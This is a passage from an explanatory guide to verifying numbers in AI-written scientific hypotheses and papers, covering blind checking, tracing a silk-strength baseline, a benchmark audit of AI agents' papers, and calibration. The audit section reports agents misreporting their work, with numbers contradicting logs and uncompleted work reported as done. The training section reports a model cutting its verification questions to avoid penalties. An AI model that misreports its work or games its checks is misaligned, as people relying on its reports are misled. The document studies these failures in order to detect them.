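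*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba in which a single language model plays three roles. The Solver answers a user's query from a set of documents. The Proposer reads that answer and writes a question for each important number in it, worded so that the number is the only correct reply. The Checker receives the questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer or the numbers taken from it. For each question, it states its evidence and then answers, or replies that it cannot answer.

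The system trains the model with a reward of 0 if every number from the Checker equals the Solver's, and −1 if any number differs. The Checker answers each question several times and the system uses the majority answer, which reduces random errors.

Training raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 57% to 85% on a test of whether a supplied document fully supports the model's answers. Its average on two other sets of tests for unsupported statements rose from 55% to 75%. It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to the blinding. To separate the effects of the system's parts, Li and colleagues varied the reward and whether the Checker was trained along with the Solver, but they did not compare a blind Checker with one that can see the answer. The case for blinding therefore rests mainly on the reasonable argument that a checker that sees an answer tends to repeat its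 errors.

The training also had the side effect of reducing the number of questions per answer over time, since a figure that no question covers cannot produce a mismatch. Requiring at least three questions largely stopped the decline. Anyone who uses a model to extract claims from a hypothesis should likewise count the figures independently, because a claim missing from the list will not be checked.

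Blind checking is easy to do without the training. For the silk baseline, a good question would be "At what tensile stress, in GPa, do silkworm filaments break after removal of the gum?" It includes every field of the record except the value. "Does silk break at 0.5 to 1.0 GPa?" gives the answer away. "How strong is traditional silk?" has no single answer, and trying to write the question reveals this fault in the proposal.

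The method checks whether a number agrees with the documents supplied, so it can be no better than the search that found them. For a predicted value, such as the composite's 1.5 GPa, it should report that the documents do not contain the number.

### The silk baseline, traced

The record doesn't name a species, so the search has to cover more than one. *The mechanical design of spider silks* (Gosline, Guerette and colleagues, 1999) and the review *Silk-based biomaterials* (Altman, Diaz and colleagues, 2003) are widely used summaries and a good place to start. All the values below come from tensile tests, in which a machine pulls a fibre until it breaks. Dragline is the silk a spider uses for its safety line and the frame of its web.

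| Silk | Treatment | Specimen | Strength (GPa) | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silkworm (*Bombyx mori*) | Gum left on | Natural double thread | 0.50 | Altman and colleagues |
| Silkworm | Gum removed | Single filaments | 0.61–0.69 | Altman and colleagues |
| Silkworm | Not stated | Average of earlier data | 0.74 | Altman and colleagues |
| Silkworm | Not stated | Cocoon silk | 0.6 | Gosline and colleagues |
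| Spider (*Nephila clavipes*) | Spun naturally or drawn from the spider | Dragline | 0.88–0.97 | Altman and colleagues |
| Spider (*Araneus diadematus*) | None | Dragline | 1.1 | Gosline and colleagues |

The treatment changes the calculated result partly because the gum adds to the fibre's cross-section but bears little of the load. Pulling speed and humidity also matter, but the summary tables do not give them beside each value, so a strict check would also consult the original experiments. The way the fibre was collected matters too. Shao and Vollrath (2002), in *Surprising strength of silkworm silk*, showed that silkworm silk drawn out under controlled conditions can approach the properties of spider dragline.

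A search for silk strengths will also find *Silk reinforced with graphene or carbon nanotubes spun by spiders* (2015). Its reinforced fibres are the wrong material for this record, and only measurements of the untreated silk could support a baseline.

The accuracy of the 0.5 to 1.0 GPa range depends on what "traditional silk" means. It probably means silkworm silk, because the proposal criticises traditional processing for boiling the silk, which is how manufacturers remove the gum from silkworm cocoons. In that case, the table supports the lower part of the range well but not the upper part, since its silkworm values stop at 0.74 GPa. If the phrase includes spider silk, the top of the range is too low. The verdict is "partly traceable". The range looks like the suspected blend of silkworm and spider values, though a person summarising "silk" loosely could have written the same range.

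The proposal's lithium bromide recipe dissolves the silk, which destroys the structure that the animal gave the fibre. Films cast from dissolved silk usually break at around 0.1 GPa or less. Fibres respun from the solution can be much stronger, but their strength depends heavily on how they are spun. If the composite is a cast film, using a value for natural fibre as the baseline attributes it to the wrong material, even if the value itself is correct.

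As with the nylon, the claimed gain depends on the baseline. A composite with a strength of 1.5 GPa would be 50% stronger than a baseline of 1.0 GPa, 2.3 times as strong as gum-free silkworm filaments at about 0.65 GPa, and 15 times as strong as a film at 0.1 GPa. A corrected proposal would specify the form of the composite and take its baseline from silk in the same form. For a fibre, it could state that single silkworm filaments without gum break at 0.61 to 0.69 GPa, and cite the original tests.

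## Why is finding the same value in a source not enough?

The review of spider silks by Gosline and colleagues, which supplied some of the strengths used to trace the silk baseline, has a table comparing silk with other materials. The table lists 1.5 GPa twice, as the strength of high-tensile steel and as the stiffness of tendon collagen. Someone who only checked whether "1.5 GPa" occurs in a respected paper on silk would find that it does, although neither entry is the strength of a silk composite.

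Nobody seems to have counted how often AI-written hypotheses attach a real figure to the wrong thing. The closest evidence comes from finished research papers written by AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. These papers are easier to check than hypotheses because the agents leave behind the files their experiments produced. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues used those files to investigate where unsupported numbers came from.

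### Papers with their evidence attached

The papers come from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each problem, a scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and set the conditions for a good follow-up. The agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to return a new paper with its own code and logs. All the experiments were computational. The instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to a log entry.

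Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, giving 135 submissions. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged each submission against a list of specific questions. Some questions concern integrity, such as whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the code does what the paper describes. A submission must pass every integrity question to pass what is called the gate. To reduce random variation, the judge graded each submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if it passed in at least three gradings.

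Only 21 submissions passed: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by the other six agents. Among the 114 failures, Lee and colleagues counted 90 papers that did not match their code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 that reported work the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one fault. Only two presented a result as computed when the agent had typed it into the code.

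The exact pass rate depends on the judge. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents under test. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same questions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, so the ranking was not simply due to GPT-6 Astra favouring its own maker. A pass is also limited evidence that a paper's numbers are right, because a paper typically contained dozens of numbers and the official judge had only two or three questions about them.

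Many of the failures were small discrepancies between a paper and the record. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. But finding that a number contradicts the evidence doesn't show how it got into the paper.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the sentence or table cell containing it and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

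| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Excluding the last row, 53 of 211 claims had no proper support, and for 47 of those (89%), the same value existed elsewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many claims that the team's software had already verified. When the team reweighted it to represent the papers as a whole, the share fell to 81%.

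Some of the mix-ups would mislead a reader badly. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method. The files contained 0.0453, but it was a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, and it came from a different run. Another paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new quantum method (fidelity measures how close a computed quantum state is to the correct one), but that value belonged to the baseline, the old method. In a third case, the "average" of three runs was the result of a single run.

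The labels are fairly reliable, though both annotators belonged to the research team. After a review led one annotator to correct four labels that broke the written rules, the two agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five changed to "wrong source". This suggests that it is sometimes hard to tell a traceable number from a misattributed one.

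### A checker that reads the context

Labelling by hand is slow, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program to do the tracing. It uses no language model and always gives the same result for the same files. It compares a paper with the files behind it, whereas tools such as statcheck and GRIM test whether a paper's statistics are consistent with each other.

It first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It skips plain whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. With each number it keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, if the number is in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.

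The evidence consists only of files that the agent's programs wrote, such as result tables and logs. The checker ignores the agent's notes and code, because repeating a number in prose doesn't show that an experiment produced it. The checker keeps each number in the result files together with the words that label it.

The next step is to match values at the precision the paper reports. If the paper gives a value *v* with *d* decimal places, a value *u* in the files matches when

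|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For 0.8749, which has four decimal places, the tolerance is 0.00005, so a recorded value of 0.87487 matches but 0.8748 does not. A percentage can also match its decimal form, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

A simple search would stop there. The checker goes on to score how well the words around the claim agree with the words attached to each matching entry:

*s* = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

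C is the set of content words around the claim, and E is the set of words attached to the entry. The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and |C ∪ E| counts the distinct words across both sets. Suppose the claim has 12 content words and the entry has 6. If they share four, there are 14 distinct words, and the score is 4 / (√14 × √12), or about 0.31. If they share only one, there are 17 distinct words, and the score is about 0.07. A long, generic label scores poorly because it adds many distinct words but few shared ones. The checker takes the best score among the matches, excluding bulk data such as long lists of raw values, and requires that score to be at least 0.12.

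A good score can still be a coincidence, especially when the files contain hundreds of similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the scoring with decoys, which are false values close to the real one. It moves the last decimal place up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, so for 0.8749 the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. It then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / (1 + number of decoys)

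and requires *p* to be at most 0.1. With ten decoys, *p* is 1/11, or 0.09, if the real value beats them all. A single decoy that does equally well raises it to 2/11, or 0.18, and the claim fails.

A claim that passes both tests is "certified". One that matches a value but fails at least one test is "unattributed", and one with no match outside the bulk data is "untraced".

In the labelled sample, one paper reported that a "half-chain entropy", a measure of how strongly the two halves of a quantum system are linked, rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched this number. The better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, and no decoy scored as high. The checker certified the claim, and the annotators also judged it traceable.

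Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for one version of its model. This value matched 24 entries, so a search for the number alone would have seemed to support the claim. But the best-scoring entry was a configuration setting, which someone chooses before a run, so it can't be the run's result. The entry scored 0.11, only just below the threshold, and the checker left the claim unattributed. The team had set the threshold before labelling any claims, though, and the annotators labelled the claim "wrong source".

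### How well each check worked

The table compares four ways of checking the 211 labelled claims. The last column reports a separate test on 1,351 claims, in which the team changed each value by seven units in its last decimal place and counted how often the method accepted the false value.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) | False values accepted |
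| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value occurs anywhere in the result files | 158 | 50 | 87% |
| Value occurs outside bulk data, and the context score is high enough | 95 | 8 | 19% |
| Full checker, with context score and decoys | 78 | 7 | 1% |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5.5) | About 150 | 19 | Not tested |

Searching for the value alone is almost useless for detecting unsupported claims, because it accepted between 87% and 95% of them, depending on the sample. The context score removed most of these. Adding the decoy test made little difference to the labelled claims, but it greatly reduced the number of false values accepted. It should therefore matter more when a model has invented a number that happens to resemble a real one.

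The full checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, or 92%. With so few claims, the true figure could plausibly lie between 84% and 97%. The checker also certified only an estimated 23% of all the claims in the papers.

The language model had the opposite weakness. Given the same written guide, passage and three candidate entries as the annotators, it recognised about 95% of the traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. This is worrying because most people would probably automate the job by asking a language model whether a source supports a sentence. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. A sensible procedure is to have the program certify the claims it can, then have a language model sort the rest for a person to review.

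Another approach is to record the source of each number during writing. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a research system that tags every sentence containing a number with a line of its experiment log. A program confirmed that 627 of 639 numbers agreed with the tagged line to within 5%. The tags save a lot of searching, but the program compares only the numbers. If a sentence gives the standard deviation as the mean and is tagged with the standard deviation's line, it still passes.

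### Misattributed or invented?

The results for false values also make it harder to tell where the unsupported numbers came from. A value that was wrong by construction had an 87% chance of matching something in the agent's files. An invented number would presumably match about as often, and an annotator who saw the match might label it "wrong source". Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had that label, which is roughly the share one might see even if the agents had invented all of them.

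This comparison is rough. The false values were close to real results, and the files are likely to contain many numbers in that range. An invented number could be further from the real result. The annotators also didn't treat every match as a source, since at least three of the six "not found" numbers matched something in the files.

Individual cases are better evidence. An agent plausibly copied the fidelity of 0.9992 from the wrong run, because the files list that value under the right metric but for the baseline. It is much less clear what happened in a paper that said a quantum circuit needed more operations by a factor of 1.57, because the matching entry was a log line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the matches were unrelated lines like this.

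The conclusion that misattribution is a major failure in this benchmark is therefore plausible, but "four in five" is too precise. There is stronger evidence that a search for the value alone would have passed nearly all the unsupported numbers, whatever their origin. However, this evidence comes from 18 submissions to one benchmark, all about computational research.

### Why "not verified" doesn't mean false

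The strict checker did not certify 126 of the labelled claims. The annotators traced 80 of these to the right result, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong for about 63% of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed in one part of the sample. For 13 of them, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and many words unrelated to the one being checked. In six cases, the decoys scored equally well, as happens in large grids of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. These failures come from wording and file-keeping and are no reason to think that a number is wrong.

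A value that appears in no file is not necessarily invented. Some of the six "not found" numbers were quoted from earlier literature, and others seem to have been calculated by the agent while writing and never saved. FabScore (by Chen, Zhao and colleagues), a similar audit of AI-written papers, has a coding agent check each number by reading and running the code, and it uses separate verdicts for "unverifiable" and "fabricated" numbers.

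Comparisons between agents need the same caution. When the team ran the checker on 99 submissions, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The team attributes this gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable claims regardless of the agent. This explanation seems incomplete, because a checker that found only half of GPT-6 Astra's traceable numbers could not correctly certify three quarters of all its numbers. The checker must work better on that agent's files, perhaps because they have clearer labels. Some low-scoring agents may have reported sound numbers from badly labelled files.

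### From result files to published papers

The baseline values in a hypothesis come from published papers, where it is easy to pick up a value that belongs to a different material. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, collected band gaps by hand from 200 randomly chosen papers. (The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current in a semiconductor.) They found 96 values in sentences that mentioned more than one material or value, and 43 in sentences with a single material and a single value. One sentence in the first group gives a band gap of about 1.13 electronvolts for one form of molybdenum diselenide and zero for three others.

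Language models make this error when they read papers. Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, examined 40 mistakes that a model made in extracting properties of alloys, such as strength and hardness. Twenty-five were confusions, and in most of these the model assigned one material's property to another. *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave 11.303 ångströms as an alloy's lattice constant, which is the spacing of the repeating pattern of atoms in a crystal. The source paper had reported that value for small crystals of a titanium–nickel compound.

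The nearest equivalent to the labelled sample of agents' papers comes from Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, to build a database of electro-optic coefficients, which describe how much a crystal changes its bending of light when someone applies a voltage. The coefficient depends on the direction in the crystal and on whether the crystal is free to deform, so each value needs several labels. For three well-known papers, they compared 112 values that had passed their automatic checks with a reference compiled by hand:

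| Result of the comparison | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Matches in every field | 64 |
| Slightly off (by 2–5%) | 4 |
| Right number, wrong direction in the crystal | 11 |
| Right number, wrong condition (free or clamped) | 2 |
| Wrong by a power of ten, from a unit error | 4 |
| Direction missing from the reference | 17 |
| Value missing from the reference | 10 |

A search for the digits would find the 13 misattributed values in the original papers. Here too, a failure to match did not prove an error. Although 48 values did not fully match the reference, Manoj and colleagues could show defects in only 30 of the 112. They did not confirm any invented values in the project. This offers limited reassurance about hypotheses, because their model was given the paper and the software held back numbers that did not appear word for word in the source.

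The shares of misattributed and invented numbers in these studies should not be applied to AI-written hypotheses. The benchmark agents had real results they could mix up, and GPT-4o had real papers. The version of SciAgents that wrote the silk proposal had neither when it chose its numbers, so it could easily have invented a larger share of the unsupported ones.

Published papers also quote each other's values, which result files mostly don't do. The software that Manoj and colleagues used excluded 86 values that a paper had cited or included for comparison. Without that step, each would have entered the database as a new measurement, often under the wrong material. Five papers that give the same strength for silkworm silk may all be repeating one test, in which case their agreement is no more evidence than the original measurement.

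Errors are even more likely when someone looks for impressive figures. Manoj and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which they knew every error, and 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong before cleaning. A model or a person searching the literature for the strongest precedent runs a similar risk, because the highest value they find can easily be the result of a misplaced decimal point or belong to a stronger material.

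### Testing a match for the silk proposal

A reader can do both of the checker's tests by hand on a published source. The context test compares the fields one by one, as for the silk baseline. For the 1.5 GPa in the table by Gosline and colleagues, the entries would be "steel, tensile strength" and "tendon collagen, stiffness". Neither supports a claim about the strength of silk, because both are for other materials and the second is also for a different quantity.

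For the decoy test, the checker's spacing around the claimed 1.5 GPa gives ten false values: 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5. After rounding, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 match measured strengths in the table of natural silks used to trace the baseline, but 1.5 matches none. A wider search would probably find a silk or silk composite with a strength of about 1.5 GPa, but it would find many of the decoys too, so the match alone would be weak evidence. The 30% energy saving is even less suited to this kind of search, because "30%" occurs in a great many papers.

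The tests cannot support the prediction itself. The agents' papers described experiments that had already produced files, so a correct number would match an entry in those files. The silk composite will have no such entry until somebody makes it and pulls it until it breaks. The verdict for 1.5 GPa should therefore be "prediction, no derivation given" rather than "not found".

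## How can false precision be recognised?

Readers normally take the number of digits in a figure as a sign of its accuracy, so too many digits can create false precision. Giving a figure without a range can do the same. For example, the 1.5 GPa predicted for the silk composite has no derivation, and nothing in the proposal indicates how far off it could be.

Significant figures are the digits that carry information about a number's size, leaving out zeros that only place the decimal point. "1.5 GPa" has two, which by convention means that the true value lies between 1.45 and 1.55 GPa. "1.50 GPa" has three, which narrows the range to 1.495 to 1.505 GPa. The convention is ambiguous for whole numbers that end in zeros, since "30%" could have one significant figure or two.

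Converting units often adds surplus digits. A calculator converts 1.5 GPa to 217,557 pounds per square inch, which has six significant figures where the original had two. Rounded to two significant figures, the result is about 220,000.

Counting digits catches only crude cases. Most of the silk figures are round numbers and would pass, but even "1.5" is too precise here. It implies a range of 1.45 to 1.55 GPa, or about 3% either way, while the published strengths used to trace the baseline run from 0.61 to 0.69 GPa for gum-free silkworm filaments, or about 6% either way. It would be odd to know the composite's strength twice as exactly as that of silk itself when nobody has made the composite.

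Stating the uncertainty, as in "0.65 ± 0.04 GPa", is safer than relying on the number of digits to imply it. The writer also has to explain what the ± means, because it could be the spread between single fibres or the uncertainty of their average. For 25 fibres, the spread is five times larger than the uncertainty of the average.

### Carrying uncertainty through a calculation

An uncertain input makes everything calculated from it uncertain. The table shows the composite's predicted gain over the low and high ends of the silk baseline, and how that gain changes if the composite's strength is also uncertain by 0.3 GPa.

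| Strength of composite | Gain over 0.5 GPa | Gain over 1.0 GPa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 GPa | 140% | 20% |
| 1.5 GPa | 200% | 50% |
| 1.8 GPa | 260% | 80% |

Even if 1.5 GPa were exactly right, the gain could be anywhere from 50% to 200%, depending on the baseline. Any single percentage hides this range, including the 100% calculated from the middle of the baseline. The proposal's prediction for fracture toughness has the same problem. It is 100–150 J/m² against a baseline of 50–100 J/m², so the gain could be anywhere from zero to 200%.

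Combining the extremes of every input tends to exaggerate the uncertainty, because independent errors seldom all go the worst way. For a ratio *r* = *a*/*b* with small, independent errors, the usual rule is

δ*r*/*r* = √[(δ*a*/*a*)² + (δ*b*/*b*)²]

where δ marks the uncertainty of each quantity. Suppose the composite's strength is 1.5 ± 0.3 GPa (20%) and the baseline is 0.65 ± 0.04 GPa (6%). The ratio is then uncertain by 21%, so the composite is 2.3 ± 0.5 times as strong. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the composite, and a perfect baseline would only reduce the 21% to 20%.

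An estimated saving is less reliable than the two numbers it comes from, because modest errors in two large numbers can be large relative to the difference between them. If the old process uses 100 ± 10 units of energy and the new one uses 70 ± 10, the saving is 30%, give or take 12 percentage points. Shared errors matter less. For example, if a power meter reads 10% high for both processes, the percentage saving is unchanged.

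The silk proposal gives no energy use for either process, so a reader can't do this calculation for its 30% saving.

### Numbers that contradict each other

Some reported numbers are arithmetically impossible, and a reader can show this without looking anything up. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check for averages of whole-number answers. Suppose a hypothesis cites a pilot survey in which 28 people rated a product from 1 to 7, with a mean of 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. Since 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 answers gives a mean of 5.19.

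With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean with random decimals would fail the test about 72% of the time. The test weakens as the sample grows, and it stops working at about 100 people for means with two decimals. For percentages with one decimal, the limit is about 1,000 people.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 psychology articles. It applied to 71 of them, and 36 of those had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each case. The test needs whole-number data and the right sample size, so it can give a false alarm if a few people skipped the question.

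A program called statcheck does something similar for significance tests. These tests produce a statistic, such as *t*, and a *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Statcheck recomputes the *p*-value from the statistic and its degrees of freedom (a number related to sample size) and compares it with the reported one, allowing for rounding. For example, it accepts "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05" because the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives a *p* just under .05. A *t* of exactly 2.0 would give .055.

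Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 *p*-values. Half of the papers with readable tests contained at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed whether a result counted as significant. Statcheck reads only results in one standard format and mostly skips tables, and it found about two thirds of the results that a manual search did. Journals can still benefit from it. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that adopted the program with two similar ones, across more than 7,000 articles, and found that adoption was associated with a steep decline in reporting inconsistencies.

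Both checks suit hypotheses that cite survey answers, pilot data or earlier trials, mostly in psychology and medicine. They can't test the silk proposal, because tensile strength is not a whole-number score and the proposal reports no significance tests. A failed check proves that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which number is wrong or why. Passing proves less when a language model wrote the whole paper, because a model that invents a *t* statistic can easily supply the matching *p*-value. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), on detecting fabricated tables, points out that these tools were not designed for such papers.

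### Recomputing the power of a proposed study

For a study that nobody has run, the most useful calculation is often that of statistical power, the chance that the study will detect an effect of the stated size. An AI-written plan might have two groups of 30 people, an expected standardised effect of 0.5 (half the standard deviation between individuals) and a stated power of 80%.

The expected value of the *t* statistic is the effect times the square root of half the group size:

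0.5 × √(30/2) ≈ 1.94

With 58 degrees of freedom, *t* has to exceed about 2.00 to be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level. The expected result is slightly below this threshold, so the study has only about a 48% chance of a significant result, by an exact calculation.

At least one of the plan's three numbers must therefore be wrong. Reaching 80% power would take either about twice as many people or an effect of roughly 0.74. This check works for any proposal that states a group size, an effect and a power, and it takes seconds with a free calculator. It can't test whether an effect of 0.5 is realistic.

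### Asking for the same figure many times

A model that gives one number in a proposal might give a different one on another attempt. A reader can check by asking for the same figure 20 times, in a new session each time so that the model can't see its earlier answers. As in blind checking, the question should describe the composite and leave out the 1.5 GPa. If the answers range from 0.4 to 2 GPa, the original figure was just one of many the model could have given, and its second digit is not meaningful.

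The model's temperature setting, which controls the randomness in each choice of token, should stay at its normal value. At the lowest setting, answers to a repeated question will be nearly identical whether or not the model has a basis for them.

A wide spread across repeated runs is good evidence of false precision, but close agreement does little to show that a number is accurate, because repetition reveals only random error. A model that has learned a typical value for "strong new composite" may give that value every time. Both silk runs, for example, gave 1.5 GPa even though the materials were quite different.

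In *Evaluating the performance and robustness of LLMs in materials science Q&A*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a model fall back on stock values in this way. They gave seven models the compositions of steels from a data set of 312 and asked for the yield strength, the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently. Each question came with 5 to 25 solved examples, which the team picked from the steels closest in composition, from the most distant, or at random.

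With 25 close examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was off by 80.5 megapascals (MPa) on average, nearly the same as the 79.9 MPa error of a specialised machine-learning system, although the two tests differed. With distant examples, its errors were much larger and it gave the same few values for many different steels. Researchers call this repetition mode collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning that the model can't predict reliably in that case and that an experiment would be especially informative.

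The team tested models from 2023 to early 2025 but showed the collapse in detail only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, run at the lowest sampling temperature. The repeated values were answers about different steels, so the result is only indirect evidence about asking the same question repeatedly. If a model gives one value for many steels, it will probably also give that value each time someone asks about one of them, and the agreement will not be evidence about that steel.

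Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, gives more recent evidence that a prediction can depend surprisingly little on the thing being tested. Koyun had models predict the difference between treatment and comparison groups in 655 clinical trials. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than that of always guessing the average difference, and it was still 46% lower when Koyun hid the treatment. The model made some use of the treatment, and the rest of a trial's description often hints at the type of drug, but most of the model's accuracy came from how trials of that kind usually turn out.

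A reader can test a figure by asking the model the same question without the new idea. If the model predicts 1.5 GPa for the composite both with and without dandelion pigment, the figure is no evidence that the pigment helps.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that forecasts can agree more closely without becoming more accurate. In 72 planned experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast how changes to a toxicity-prediction program would affect the program's accuracy. The model made each forecast twice. In one condition it saw only a description of the experiment, and in another it also saw a card with a proposed explanation and specific predictions. The cards brought the paired forecasts 64.5% closer together, but the average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204 on the program's accuracy scale. When the team repeated the test with a smaller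 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the forecasts again moved closer together, but the error rose by about a tenth.

These were secondary results, and the size of the effect varied between runs. The likely explanation is that two forecasts that start from the same suggested number will end up near it, and near each other, whether or not the number is right. In a separate test on artificial data, Ning and colleagues gave the model a true explanation of how the data worked. The model's average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, while its paired forecasts moved further apart.

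### Asking for a range, and scoring it

A reader can ask the model to state its uncertainty instead of inferring it from repeated answers. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) ask for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a stated confidence, in stated units. When they specified 90% confidence, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true answer rose from 68% to 75%.

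For the silk composite, the question could be "Give a range in GPa that you are 90% confident will contain the average strength of ten fibres." Naming the measurement matters because "a 90% confidence interval for the strength" could mean only the statistical error of an average, which leaves out the possibility that the whole prediction is wrong.

One miss proves little, since a perfect forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. Over many questions, the share of ranges that contain the true value, called the coverage, should be about 90%. Coverage alone would reward absurdly wide ranges, so researchers also use the interval score, where lower is better:

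score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside

Here α is the permitted share of misses, so for 90% ranges it is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 times the distance. Suppose one model predicts 1.4–1.6 GPa and another predicts 0.5–1.8 GPa. If the composite breaks at 1.5 GPa, they score 0.2 and 1.3, so the narrow range has the better (lower) score. If it breaks at 0.8 GPa, the narrow range scores 0.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 12.2, while the wide one still scores 1.3. A model can therefore expect its best average score when the range it gives matches its actual uncertainty.

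Researchers have measured coverage on several kinds of question. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used rough-estimate questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked for population statistics on health, personality and jobs. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models on estimating cause and effect from data. *QuantSightBench* uses questions about figures in later news, and the other two studies use questions about the results of experiments.

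| Study | Models | Stated confidence | Actual coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epstein and colleagues | Small models, mostly from 2024 | 99% | About 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9–44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| *CausalDS* | Twelve | 95% | 39% |
| Ning and colleagues, tests on 24 data sets | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 45.8–53.5% |
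| Koyun | Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% | 70% |
| Koyun | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 58–63% |

The ranges were too narrow in every study. The questions differ too much for the rows to be directly comparable, and Hobor and colleagues asked for a "confidence interval" on a population percentage, which may partly explain their very low figures. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally did better than older ones, so the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy may since have narrowed. The last three rows are the most relevant to hypotheses. In those rows, ranges given with 80% or 90% confidence contained the result between 46% and 70% of the time.

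Asking a model for a higher confidence level doesn't necessarily produce a wider range. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges, the ranges contained the true value 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. Hobor and colleagues reported that more reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem either.

The width of a range is still useful for comparing predictions. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions for the clinical trials had an average error of 9.8 percentage points, but the quarter with the narrowest ranges had an average error of 3.9. A reader with 50 AI-written hypotheses could reasonably use the widths to decide which figures to distrust most, while ignoring the stated 90%.

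Statistical recalibration works better than asking the model again. A laboratory could ask a model for 90% ranges for 30 composites that the laboratory has already measured, then calculate how much to widen the ranges so that they contain 28 of the 30 results (slightly over 90%, to allow for the small sample). If they must be three times as wide, a new range of 1.2–1.8 GPa becomes 0.6–2.4 GPa. This technique, called conformal prediction, brought the share of ranges containing the true value close to the stated level for both Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues. It relies on the new question resembling the old ones, and a laboratory may have measured few materials that resemble silk mixed with dandelion pigment.

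## Can a calculation rule out a number before any experiment?

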